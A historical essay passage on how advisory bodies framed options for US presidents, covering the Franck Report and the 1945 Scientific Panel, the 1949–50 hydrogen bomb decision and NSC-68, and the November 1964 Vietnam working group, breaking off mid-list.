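On 2 June Arthur Compton told his staff in Chicago what the committee had concluded. Several of them objected and formed a group under James Franck, a Nobel laureate, to write a second opinion. The members included Leo Szilard, a physicist who had long been uneasy about the bomb, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the text. They finished on 11 June.

The Franck Report was mainly about what would happen after the war. It argued that other countries could have nuclear bombs within ten years, and that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. A surprise attack on Japan, it argued, would make such an agreement much harder to reach, because nobody would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and then suddenly used it. The report proposed a demonstration "before the eyes of representatives of all the United Nations" in a desert or on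 a barren island. It did not rule out bombing Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, and Franck left the report with an assistant. Arthur Compton had added a covering note that criticised the group for ignoring the lives that using the bomb would probably save. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History doubts that Stimson ever saw the report. *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016) says that Stimson responded to it by asking the Scientific Panel for its view. In either case, the report went to the Panel, and Compton, who had already criticised it in his note, was one of the Panel's four members.

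### The Panel's two pages

*Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) is the Panel's two-page answer, dated 16 June and signed by Oppenheimer for all four members. It begins by restating the request to comment on "the initial use of the new weapon", which assumed that the bomb would be used. The Panel wanted the bomb's use to help improve international relations, and it recognised "our obligation to our nation to use the weapons" to save American lives. It had therefore accepted a duty to use the bomb before it discussed any alternative.

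The Panel was fairly open about the disagreement among scientists, reporting that opinions ranged from a purely technical demonstration to whichever military use would best induce surrender. It explained that supporters of a demonstration wanted to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Their opponents stressed the lives that immediate use could save, and thought such use would improve the chances of preventing war in general. The Panel recorded this dissent fairly as far as it went, but gave no names or numbers.

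The Panel sided with the second group and gave its reasoning in one line: "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". It did not describe any demonstration it had considered. It also did not apply the same test to military use, since it never claimed that dropping one or two bombs on Japan was likely to end the war.

This test was also the wrong one for the Franck Report's proposal. As von Hippel and Yoshida point out, the Chicago group wanted to show the bomb to the Allies to prepare for arms control. The Panel considered a demonstration to the Japanese government, meant to end the war. The Panel's paper does not discuss the possibility that a demonstration could fail to end the war but still help prepare for arms control.

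The next clause, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use", is much broader. It follows from the previous clause only if a demonstration was the sole alternative. There were others, including a promise about the emperor, a longer blockade, and waiting for the Soviet Union to enter the war. The Panel lacked the knowledge to judge them. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that its members "didn't know beans about the military situation" and did not know whether an invasion was inevitable. In the last paragraph of its report, the Panel itself had disclaimed any "special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" that the bomb raised. Whether an alternative was acceptable depended on those problems, but a hurried reader could easily remember the conclusion without the disclaimer.

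The phrase "direct military use" is also too broad to guide a decision. It could mean attacking a military base, supporting an invasion, or destroying a city with or without a warning, and the Panel did not choose among these. On 21 June the committee nevertheless reaffirmed its own, more specific recommendation. Teaching American History's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) gives the wording, which called for using the bomb at the earliest opportunity, without warning, on a military installation or war plant near homes or other vulnerable buildings.

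The Panel did change the committee's mind about keeping the bomb secret until after the attack. Its first recommendation was to tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to invite their suggestions for cooperation. Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes how, on 21 June, the committee advised Truman to mention at the Potsdam conference that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon. This was much less than the Panel had asked for, and at Potsdam Truman only hinted at the weapon. When Stimson quoted the Panel's paper in 1947, he left out its recommendation to tell the other countries and italicized the words about "no acceptable alternative".

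A demonstration may still have been a bad idea. Von Hippel and Yoshida consider a night explosion over Tokyo Bay. The fireball would have been brightest after about 1.5 seconds and faded to a tenth of that brightness by about 8 seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and it would have left no lasting damage to inspect. An explosion over a forest near Tokyo would have flattened and burned trees across an area 3 kilometres wide. Von Hippel and Yoshida think that might "possibly" have done as much to end the war as the bombing of two distant cities. A leader could have compared versions like these with an attack, but the Panel gave Stimson only its verdict.

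### Dissent by other routes

Disagreement continued after 21 June, and some of it reached Stimson. On 26 June, after the committee had reaffirmed its recommendation, Harrison sent him a summary of the Franck Report's main arguments.

The next day Bard, the navy's representative, broke with the other members. In *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* (1945), he asked for a warning two or three days before the attack. He also suggested that American envoys meet Japanese representatives on the China coast, tell them about the bomb and the Soviet position, and pass on any assurances Truman wanted to give about the emperor. He thought nobody could estimate the chances of success and wrote that "the only way to find out is to try it out." Harrison sent the memorandum to Stimson on 28 June.

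Stimson wrote in 1947 that Bard had later changed his view, but Bard wrote that he had felt Japan should have a warning ever since he became involved with the programme. If he remembered this correctly, he had doubts on 1 June and voted for the recommendation anyway, so the unanimous vote concealed a disagreement. It is unclear whether his argument reached Truman. Burr notes that the historian Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that the two men spoke. The historian Barton Bernstein replies that Bard later denied it and that the White House appointment logs support the denial.

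In July Arthur Compton had more than 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory polled on five options, from all-out use of the bomb to keeping its existence secret. About two-thirds favoured a preliminary demonstration. That figure overstates support for the Franck Report, because it combines people who wanted a demonstration in an uninhabited place with people who wanted one on a military objective in Japan, which would have been an attack. The poll also came about a month after the Panel had answered the question, and there is no sign that it affected any later advice.

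Szilard tried to reach the president directly with a petition dated 17 July. It opposed atomic attacks at least until the United States had published detailed surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. The U.S. Army gives the number of signatures as 64, while the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History gives 69 from Chicago and another 67 from the project's site at Oak Ridge. Truman, who was in Europe, never saw the petition, and Stimson did not see it before Hiroshima. The Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb* lists it in a file on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel.

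The committee met again on 19 July, three days after the successful test in New Mexico. The test had removed some of the doubts about whether the bomb would work, so this was an obvious moment to reconsider a demonstration. The notes of the Interim Committee (1945) show that Harrison read out the cables he and Stimson had exchanged about the test, and that the members agreed to send Oppenheimer a letter of congratulations. They spent most of the meeting on a draft law for a peacetime atomic energy commission, and whether and how to use the bomb was not on the agenda.

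### Was the decision already made?

Comparing the Panel's report with the Franck Report comes close to testing whether the choice of drafter affected the advice. Two groups of Manhattan Project scientists wrote about the first use of the bomb within a week of each other. Both understood the weapon well, and neither knew much about Japanese politics. The Franck Report, written in Chicago, put arms control first and recommended a demonstration. The Panel gave more weight to saving American lives in the war and could not propose a demonstration worth trying. So it did matter who wrote the paper, but this does not show that the Panel was more biased than Franck's group, which chose its own question and had a cause to argue for.

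The best argument that the committee did not skew the options is that it had none to narrow, because the government had assumed all along that it would use the bomb. Burr reports Bernstein's view that Truman never questioned this assumption. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, describes Truman's decision as one "not to override previous plans to use the bomb." Many of those involved later agreed. Stimson wrote that he had never heard the president or any other responsible official suggest not using the bomb, and Arthur Compton recalled that use had seemed "a foregone conclusion".

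Such recollections are convenient for people who were defending the bombing, but documents from the time are better evidence and support the same conclusion. In his report to Truman in April, before the committee existed, Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan." Officers had already chosen a base in the Pacific. According to a State Department file record from shortly before the Potsdam conference, Britain had agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan. Groves later said that the president never ordered the attack in a formal paper. Dropping the bomb was therefore the default. If Truman did nothing, the preparations would continue, and anyone who wanted a demonstration had to persuade him to interrupt them.

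Alperovitz and the historian Martin Sherwin argue that Truman did make a real decision, because he was choosing between several forms of diplomacy and warfare. Their best evidence comes from outside the Interim Committee. Grew wrote to Truman on 13 June that failing to clarify the emperor's position would prolong the war and cost many lives. McCloy later recalled proposing to Truman on 18 June that the United States let Japan keep its emperor and, if that failed, reveal the bomb. He said that Truman was interested and that Byrnes stopped the idea, but in another account McCloy asked why they should not use the bomb. The Committee of Three (1945), made up of Stimson, Grew and the navy secretary, discussed a warning to Japan on 26 June. The warning the Allies issued from Potsdam on 26 July did not mention an atomic bomb or promise that Japan could keep its emperor.

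Some of the options that the committee neglected did reach Truman by other routes. The option of a demonstration apparently did not, or at least there is no good evidence that anyone explained it to him. A better paper from the Panel is very unlikely to have led him to give up the bomb altogether, given how much his government had already assumed and prepared.

The argument that the committee only ratified an existing plan is weaker for decisions about how to use the bomb. The Target Committee had put Kyoto at the top of its list, and Groves wanted to bomb it. Stimson refused because of the city's history and culture, and raised the matter with Truman more than once. Truman agreed, and Kyoto came off the list less than two weeks before the first attack was due. A determined senior official could therefore change the plan at a late stage. Such an official might also have secured a warning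 or a demonstration, but the supporters of a demonstration were mostly scientists in Chicago who could not get an appointment with Stimson.

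## The hydrogen bomb and NSC-68, 1949 to 1950

On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, about three years sooner than American intelligence had expected. His government then had to decide what to do about the hydrogen bomb, or "super", in which an ordinary atomic bomb would ignite hydrogen fuel and release perhaps hundreds of times as much energy. The decision began with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built American nuclear weapons. Strauss, one of its five commissioners, believed that his memorandum to the others had forced the issue (*Letter to President Harry S Truman*, 1949).

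Two review bodies then gave opposite advice. In October the AEC's scientific advisers recommended against developing the weapon. In January a committee of three senior officials recommended going ahead, and Truman agreed the same day. The committee's paper also led to NSC-68, the strategy report that argued for a large American military build-up.

### The scientists' advice

The General Advisory Committee was only partly self-commissioned, because the AEC set its questions but the law required the AEC to have the committee, and the president appointed its nine members. Its chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and another member, Enrico Fermi, had served on the 1945 Scientific Panel, and a third member, James Conant, had served on the Interim Committee, so nobody could have predicted the committee's answer from its members' record on the atomic bomb.

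The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave three versions of its question in its report to the AEC on 30 October. According to the covering letter, the committee met to consider whether the AEC was making "all appropriate progress" in the country's defence. Later in the report, the question is whether to pursue the super with high priority, and in the majority's annex it is whether to start an "all-out" effort immediately. Two of these versions are about pace, but most members went further and answered whether the weapon should exist.

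All eight members who attended thought it would be wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort then, partly for technical reasons. The bomb would probably need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, and only a full test could show whether a design worked. They still thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Only the difficulty of delivering the bomb limited its power, and they saw no way to use it on a military target without killing huge numbers of civilians.

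The advisers disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wrote in the majority annex that a super bomb "should never be produced", since it might become a weapon of genocide. They thought that if the Soviet Union built a super bomb, the United States could retaliate well enough with atomic bombs. In a minority annex that was, if anything, harsher, Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to declare it wrong in principle and invite other countries to join a pledge against it.

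The committee supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the first part of its report, it urged the AEC to study producing more bomb material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It also backed boosters, which use some tritium to improve an ordinary atomic bomb. The committee did not present these measures as an alternative way to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, though a reader could combine them into one.

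It also left out the option of letting existing work continue. According to McMahon, the senator who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the AEC's programme already aimed for a super by about 1958, so slow development would continue if Truman did nothing. The committee argued against speeding it up, and the majority argued for stopping it, but nobody explained what was wrong with leaving it alone. At a hearing in 1954, a lawyer asked Oppenheimer whether the advice opposed only a crash programme. He replied, in the record printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, that it "opposed the program."

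### Seaborg's letter

The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden during the meeting. About two weeks earlier, on 14 October, he had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort to build the super but could not conclude that the country should forgo it. He said he would need to hear good arguments before he could recommend against it.

The letter became important in 1954, when the AEC held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. Roger Robb, the AEC's lawyer, reminded him that he had described a "surprising unanimity" in October 1949. Time reports that Oppenheimer answered that everybody on the committee "expressed themselves that way", then explained that one of the nine was away. He testified that there had been no communication with Seaborg. Robb then produced the letter, and Oppenheimer said that he did not remember it.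 The AEC itself had found the letter only recently. The episode became one of the charges against his truthfulness.

People still dispute whether Oppenheimer lied or had forgotten a letter from more than four years earlier. Whether he told the other members about it in 1949 matters more for judging their advice, and that is unclear. The report does not mention the letter. It records Seaborg's absence in its opening lines, so Oppenheimer did not claim his support. But the sentence "No member of the Committee was willing to endorse this proposal" was true only of the members present, and Oppenheimer had reason to know that Seaborg, the ninth member, leaned toward endorsing it.

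Other evidence suggests that Oppenheimer did not push the committee to its conclusion. Another member, Lee DuBridge, testified that Oppenheimer gave his opinion only after everyone else had spoken. When the committee looked at the question again in early December, Oppenheimer reported that no member wanted to change the October views. Seaborg's letter was tentative, and he wrote it before he could hear the others' arguments. Still, Oppenheimer could have recorded the dissent in a sentence. Leaving it out made the scientists look more united than they were, although Truman still heard the case for the bomb from several other people.

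### What Truman had read by the end of November

The AEC could not agree either. In *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, its chairman, Lilienthal (1949), sent Truman a memorandum that set out the technical facts, gave each commissioner's position and attached the scientists' advice. Few of the papers in this history give a decision-maker so many real options. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the weapon at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controlling such weapons, then develop the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

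Even so, the memorandum misrepresented Fermi and Rabi's view. It said that they would renounce the super only if the Soviet Union did the same, but their annex contains no such condition. The AEC's drafters had taken a looser remark about the Soviet response from the summary that Oppenheimer signed and turned it into a condition. A president who read only the memorandum would have thought that Fermi and Rabi were less opposed to the bomb than they were.

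The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949) show that Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, was considering a different option. On 3 November he suggested that it might be best to stop work on the hydrogen bomb for 18 to 24 months, with the Soviet Union if possible and alone if necessary. During that time the government would seek agreements on weapons and on Germany, and would put its own economy in order. If no agreement was in sight by the end, it would build both atomic and hydrogen bombs, with public support.

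The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) were more certain. On 23 November they wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. They said it was imperative to determine whether the bomb was feasible, and that this need outweighed possible moral objections, but they did not ask for an all-out effort.

| Adviser | Develop the super? | Approach to the Soviet Union |
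|---|---|---|
| Six scientists | Never | Set an example |
| Fermi and Rabi | No | Invite a joint pledge |
| Lilienthal and Pike | Not now | Explain the decision publicly |
| Smyth | Not now, but review this if talks fail | Offer new negotiations |
| Dean and Strauss | If talks fail and the military agrees | Talk secretly first |
| Acheson, on 3 November | After a pause, if talks fail | Negotiate during the pause |
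| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Find out now whether it works | Keep the work secret |
| McMahon | Yes, as fast as possible | Offer to give it up under enforceable controls |

McMahon had the sharpest reply to the scientists. He thought they contradicted themselves by describing the super as a new kind of weapon while claiming that atomic bombs could do its job. By his figures, it would take 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one super might. But the two claims did not really conflict, because a bomb can be far more destructive than the available targets require. McMahon himself gave the areas of Moscow and Leningrad as only about 120 and 110 square miles. The AEC also expected that by 1956 the super might not add much to the total area the United States could destroy.

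His argument about Soviet intentions was stronger. The majority annex argued that American restraint might limit the arms race, and also that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one. If the Soviet Union was going to build the weapon anyway, the benefit of restraint was mostly moral and political. Neither the scientists nor their opponents had good evidence of what it would do, but Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since at least 1948. A pause might have changed how fast they worked, but McMahon and the military had not invented the danger.

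### The three-man committee

In November Truman referred the question to a special committee of the National Security Council, the body that coordinates American foreign and military policy. Its members were Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense. In July, Truman had used the council in the same way to study an expansion of atomic production.

The change of membership made a large difference. All eight scientists at the October meeting had opposed an all-out effort, and the commissioners had split three to two against development. On the new committee, only Lilienthal had come out against the bomb. Johnson supported it, and Acheson had to choose between them. Johnson and Lilienthal argued at the committee's first meeting, in December, and Acheson mostly dealt with them separately after that.

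Acheson's staff did most of the drafting. The index to the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* lists a memorandum to Acheson from R. Gordon Arneson and Adrian Fisher, the department's legal adviser, shortly before the committee's report. Arneson had been the Interim Committee's secretary in 1945.

On 31 January 1950 the committee recommended that the AEC determine whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible, which was close to what the Joint Chiefs had asked for in November. It did not recommend Acheson's pause or the Dean and Strauss plan to talk to the Soviet Union before deciding. It also proposed a review of American strategy. Lilienthal had wanted this review to come before the decision on the bomb, but it would now come after.

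Lilienthal stated his objections to the other two and then signed. The three men met with Truman at the White House for about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and they said they could. By Lilienthal's account, he began to explain his doubts, but Truman cut him short, saying that the public and congressional debate had left him no real alternative.

Truman made the decision in a seven-minute meeting, but he had known about the choice for nearly twelve weeks. The AEC's memorandum of 9 November included Lilienthal's argument in full, and Truman had passed it to Acheson within days. In January he also heard from the other side without the committee's help, when Johnson sent him another paper by the Joint Chiefs. Truman told an aide that it made a lot of sense. The committee's paper therefore narrowed the options on the last day, when he had probably already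 made up his mind.

Truman's public statement made the decision sound smaller than it was. Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, said that he had directed the AEC to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Foster, in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, later restated the order for other officials, and it covered much more than a feasibility study. The AEC and the Defense Department would set the pace jointly, and work on the rest of the weapon and its means of delivery would go on at the same time.

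The decision also dropped the idea of public discussion, which opponents and supporters of the bomb had both favoured. The scientists wanted the government to declassify enough for a public statement, the commissioners all thought public discussion was desirable, and McMahon wanted to take the entire problem to the American people. The Joint Chiefs preferred secrecy. Truman announced the programme, but his letter to Lilienthal, described in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), restricted any further official information about it.

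The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, using a design that nobody had thought of when the scientists met in 1949. The test's success does not settle whether a pause or a secret approach to the Soviet Union would have been worth trying first.

### Nitze's review

The review of strategy started at once. Under its terms of reference, quoted at the start of the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, Acheson and Johnson were to re-examine American objectives "in peace and war" in light of the Soviet Union's probable atomic bombs and possible hydrogen bombs. The special committee had worried more specifically that finding out whether the hydrogen bomb worked might prejudge the bigger decisions about it. This was the closest thing to Lilienthal's objection that survived in writing. The review group dealt mainly with the larger question of how strong the United States needed to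 be.

Paul Nitze, who had succeeded George Kennan as head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, led it. In November Kennan had worried that building the super without offering the Russians a way out would push them "against a closed door". At the same meeting Nitze had said that the burden of proof should fall on people who saw no advantage in the weapon. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, describes him as relishing the chance to persuade powerful people and despising Johnson, who wanted to hold down military spending.

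Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* puts the group at ten members. The attendance lists for two of its meetings, on 27 February and 10 March, include State and Defense department officials and National Security Council staff, but nobody from the Treasury or the Bureau of the Budget. Nobody at either meeting had the job of asking what the programme would cost or what the government would have to give up to pay for it.

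The group consulted outsiders, including two opponents of the hydrogen bomb. According to the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the State–Defense Policy Review Group* (1950), Oppenheimer read drafts of the first eight sections for an hour on 27 February, then asked whether he was right that the papers allowed "no honest escape" from an increased effort. Smyth and Chester Barnard, a business executive, read as far as the ninth section, on courses of action, before the March meeting. Barnard liked the results, according to the State Department record. Outsiders could criticise the argument, but only after the drafters had written it.

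### Four courses of action

The ninth section of the report, which went to Truman in April, lists four possible courses:

1. continue current policies and programmes
2. isolation
3. war
4. a more rapid build-up of the free world's political, economic and military strength

NSC-68 gives about three pages to the option of continuing current policies, one to isolation, two to war and about six to the build-up. These page counts come from the contents page of the National Security Council's *A Report to the President Pursuant to the President's Directive* (1950), which contains the text of NSC-68.

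NSC-68 argues that under the first course, continuing current policy, American strength would fall relative to the Soviet Union's. This would gradually force the United States to abandon its allies, so the first course would slowly turn into the second, isolation. Isolation would then let the Soviet Union dominate Europe and Asia, and the United States would eventually face it alone. The report rejects the third course, a deliberate attack, because many Americans would find it repugnant and because atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender. If a reader accepts these arguments, only the build-up remains, which NSC-68 calls "the only course" consistent with progress towards the country's goals.

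The build-up also falls between withdrawal and war, where the compromise effect would help it. That probably mattered less than the description of current policy, because few people in Truman's government wanted isolation or a surprise attack. The main competing option was the existing budget, which Johnson was defending. NSC-68 described present programmes as "dangerously inadequate". The drafters may have been right, but they wanted the build-up and also wrote the description of its main alternative.

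The two extreme courses had real supporters. Acheson had mentioned in November that "one school" favoured dropping a bomb on the Russians, and some politicians wanted to withdraw from Europe. A strategy paper could reasonably explain why both were bad ideas. It is harder to defend leaving out the options between the first course and the fourth, such as a modest increase in spending or more conventional forces paid for by cutting other programmes.

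Negotiation was not one of the four options either. NSC-68 treats it as "not a possible separate course of action" and mainly as a way to win support for building up strength. Five months earlier, Acheson had suggested a pause and a series of negotiations first, with a build-up only if they failed. He had changed his mind by April, but a president who read only NSC-68 would not have learned that his secretary of state had once suggested negotiating first.

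### The price and the Korean War

NSC-68 gave no estimate of the build-up's cost. Nitze later said he had privately guessed about $40 billion a year, roughly three times the military budget at the time, and that Acheson had told him to leave the figure out. Without a figure, an official who wanted to spend slightly more could support the fourth course as easily as one who wanted to triple the budget, and the missing middle options were harder to notice.

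Acheson, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's “Bludgeon”*, said the purpose of NSC-68 was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government. This suggests that he meant the paper to persuade officials more than to give Truman a choice. That purpose suits a speech better than a review, which is what Truman had requested.

Truman noticed that the drafters had left out the cost of the build-up. Documents collected by NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, show that instead of approving the report in April, he sent it back and asked for more work on the programmes and their costs. The simple model of a drafter's power does not allow for this response, but the drafters could not make him accept the build-up without a price.

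North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. A follow-up paper, NSC-68/1, gave the first cost estimates, and Truman approved the general approach at the end of September in NSC-68/2. He approved the build-up programme in NSC-68/4 on 14 December, after China had entered the war. The invasion did much more to persuade Truman than the four courses did. It seemed to confirm the report's warning about Soviet aggression, and it made the old budget impossible to keep in any case. NSC-68 probably had more influence on the kind of build-up than on the decision to have one, because by the time the war began Nitze's group had spent months preparing the case for a worldwide build-up, and nobody had prepared a smaller plan in the same detail.

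## The Vietnam working group of November 1964

On 1 November 1964 Viet Cong guerrillas shelled the American airbase at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam, killing four Americans and destroying five bombers. President Lyndon Johnson, who faced an election two days later, decided not to retaliate but appointed an interagency working group to re-examine American policy in Vietnam and give him alternatives. A month later he approved a first phase of limited military pressure on North Vietnam and accepted, in principle, a bombing campaign to follow.

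The fullest account of the review is *Military Pressures Against NVN*, a volume of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. It concludes that Johnson's advisers, at cabinet level and just below, compromised on a weak common proposal, "precluding any real Presidential choice among viable options". Readers can check this conclusion against the drafts from that month.

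### The group and its drafters

The working group first met on the morning of 3 November, election day. William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for Far Eastern affairs, chaired the group. Three other State Department officials sat on it, including Michael Forrestal and Robert Johnson. John McNaughton represented the office of the secretary of defense, Vice Admiral Lloyd Mustin represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Harold Ford represented the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

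The group's papers went first to senior officials called the principals, who would then recommend a course to President Johnson. An option therefore had to get through two rounds of discussion to reach him. The principals included Dean Rusk, the secretary of state; Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense; John McCone, the director of the CIA; General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs; and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser and William's brother. George Ball, Rusk's deputy, also took part.

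Johnson had asked for a thorough review, but the group took as given the aim of an independent, non-communist South Vietnam. NSAM 288, a presidential directive from earlier in 1964, had committed the United States to that aim, and the Pentagon Papers describe it as apparently not open to question. The group then divided up its work. William Bundy would define American aims and stakes, and he and McNaughton would write up the "broad options". The task list already specified three options. According to the source notes in the State Department's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7*, the same two men drafted the summary paper for the principals.

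### Five courses in October, three in November

Officials had considered a wider range of options a month before. The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes a long memorandum that Ball finished on 5 October. He set out four options: continue as before, take over the war, bomb the North, or work for a political settlement. He sent the memorandum to Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy.

On 19 October William Bundy circulated a 42-page paper of his own, after talking with McNaughton and Forrestal. He said it contained "all the apparent heresies" he could think of, and it listed five courses:

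1. continue present policies indefinitely
2. keep up systematic military pressure on North Vietnam
3. continue present programmes, but "wink at" negotiations among the Vietnamese themselves
4. continue present programmes, but take the initiative in negotiating
5. continue present programmes, add actions that made a threat of force believable, and then negotiate

The third and fourth courses involved negotiation without added military pressure. The working group considered both October papers on 7 November, so its members knew about these courses, but none of the group's three options corresponds to either. Options A, B and C roughly match the first, second and fifth courses, and all three options changed during the month.

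| Option | As first conceived | As it reached the principals |
|---|---|---|
| A | Continue current operations, with reprisals for major attacks. Refuse talks unless North Vietnam first accepts American terms. | The same, with low-level strikes on the North as a possible extension. |
| B | Add steadily heavier attacks on the North, with time to judge the results of each step. Expect talks fairly early, and keep bombing during them. | Attack faster and less flexibly. Resist talks for as long as possible. |
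| C | Add milder attacks, mainly on supply routes. Declare a willingness to talk, and stop the attacks once talks begin. | Attack a wider range of targets. Insist on all American demands when talks open. |

By late November all the options included or allowed for attacks on the North, and none offered talks on terms that North Vietnam might accept. The group advised that if outside pressure forced a conference during Option B, the United States should state its position in a way "which makes Communist acceptance unlikely". The conference would then break up quickly and the bombing could resume.

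Option C changed the most. Bundy and McNaughton first proposed a modest campaign that would lead to talks and probably to a compromise. Robert Johnson objected that the stiffer version differed little from Option B and might lead the communists to conclude that the Americans were not sincere about negotiating. Ford had the same worry. McNaughton wanted a slower pace, but also wanted to delay any conference until after several attacks on the North. Only the second suggestion appears in later descriptions of Option C.

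One of the missing October courses survived in a small way in the group's analysis of Option A, which considered what to do if South Vietnamese leaders opened their own talks with Hanoi or the Viet Cong. The United States could stand aside, or accept a conference to "cover a retreat". The group listed the likely result among the few advantages of Option A. The Vietnamese would make a deal among themselves, leading eventually to a unified communist Vietnam hostile to China. A careful reader could have found a negotiated exit there, but only as something that might happen to the United States rather than a course it could choose.

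It isn't clear why the options moved closer together. The Pentagon Papers suggest that supporters of Option C toughened it to suit the mood in Washington, and that the drafters may have made Option B harsher partly to deter senior officials from choosing it. Some evidence supports the second suggestion. On 14 November Mustin wrote that the Joint Chiefs, who were supposed to favour Option B, had not recommended operations as inflexible as those it described. The Chiefs later denied that Option B was a valid statement of any official view they knew of. Option C lay between a course that most members expected to fail and one that risked war with China, which is where the compromise effect would help it most.

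### What Johnson heard on 19 November

Johnson discussed the review with his advisers while it was still being drafted. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House* (1964), Rusk tells him that the planners have focused on three broad alternatives: "a negotiated settlement on any basis obtainable", a sharp increase in military pressure, and something in between.

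Johnson asked to hear the three options again, and William Bundy answered. His first was Option A, continuing as at present with reprisals for major attacks. His second was a "hard/fast squeeze" on the North, and his third was a slow, controlled squeeze meant to bring about negotiations. Bundy did not mention the negotiated settlement that Rusk had given as the first option. The record does not show anyone remarking on this, although Rusk and Ball were both in the room. Rusk may have described the options badly, since the working group had no such option.

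McGeorge Bundy then told Johnson that the staff were concentrating more and more on Option C and would continue to do so unless the president indicated otherwise. He added that nobody had made progress on the "devil's advocate" exercise of making a persuasive case for negotiation and withdrawal. Rusk and William Bundy replied that Ball had made some progress but had been busy with other assignments. Rusk also promised not to let irresistible momentum build behind one option.

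So Johnson knew that a case for withdrawal was supposed to be in preparation and was behind schedule. The record does not show that he asked for it. He did ask for the military to be more involved, because he could not face the leaders of Congress without having consulted the military. According to the White House's *Meeting with the President, November 19, 1964* (1964), Vietnam was only one of four main subjects that day, along with Cuba, the Congo and a proposed NATO nuclear force.

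### The lesser aims

In his early drafts, William Bundy considered what the United States should try to achieve if it could not save South Vietnam. It could hold on long enough to strengthen other parts of Asia, fight hard enough to keep its standing as an ally, and make clear that the failure had special local causes. He called these aims a fall-back position.

His draft of 8 November explained why they deserved attention. The United States could not guarantee a non-communist South Vietnam unless it was ready to defeat North Vietnam and probably China, which would risk a ground war on the scale of Korea and possibly the use of nuclear weapons. The government therefore had to consider realistically how much it would risk for South Vietnam, or whether to buy time and defend a line somewhere else.

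Mustin rejected the idea, writing that the United States had "no further fall-back position in Southeast Asia". He thought that other countries would see through any talk of local causes, which he called "sour grapes", and that a determined policy would reduce the risks instead of raising them.

The final paper kept the wording of the three aims but changed the text around them. The group now proposed only to weigh the drawbacks of accepting them. The paper reduced the passage about a Korean-scale war to an admission that strong action carried some risk of a larger conflict, and it dropped the suggestion that a lesser aim might have advantages.

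Two possible courses of action depended on these aims, but nobody worked out either in detail. In one, the United States would cap its personnel in South Vietnam at a low number and build a stronger position elsewhere, perhaps in Thailand. In the other, it would briefly bomb selected targets, publicise the failings of the South Vietnamese government, and then negotiate a compromise.

Mustin also got the intelligence assessment changed. The group's intelligence panel had written that the basic sources of communist strength in the South "remain indigenous", and that North Vietnam could keep supporting the war at a lower level even after severe damage. The panel gave bombing little chance of breaking the North's will. Mustin called this too negative, and the final version put more weight on the physical damage bombing could do. It was still fairly pessimistic, so the group still disclosed the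 central weakness of its own proposals.

### Three objections

Ford made the sharpest criticism from inside the group. *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers* (Ford, 1964) consists of two documents dated 21 November that he sent to McCone. The first, a short covering memorandum, gave the shared views of Ford and three CIA colleagues. They found the group's intelligence judgements generally sound and accepted that new courses of action were necessary to prevent South Vietnam's eventual collapse.

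Ford wrote the longer document with help from colleagues, who did not necessarily share all its judgements. He thought that Option C would probably "bog down" without a clear result, and he asked whether the United States would then really keep escalating "in search of elusive victory". He warned that South Vietnam might collapse during the bombing, and that even after a success it would need massive help for years to survive the next communist attempt to take over. He also thought a stronger version of Option A deserved more study.

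Johnson probably saw none of this. Ford had written to McCone, his own director, who did not press the same case when the principals met on 24 November. McCone urged great care about acting while South Vietnam was deteriorating, but his main complaint about the milder option was that its "negotiating mood" would weaken the effect of the bombing. If Johnson heard from the CIA through McCone, he would have got a different view from Ford's.

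The Joint Chiefs objected from the opposite side. They told McNamara that the three options did not cover the real choices, and listed five alternatives in order of intensity:

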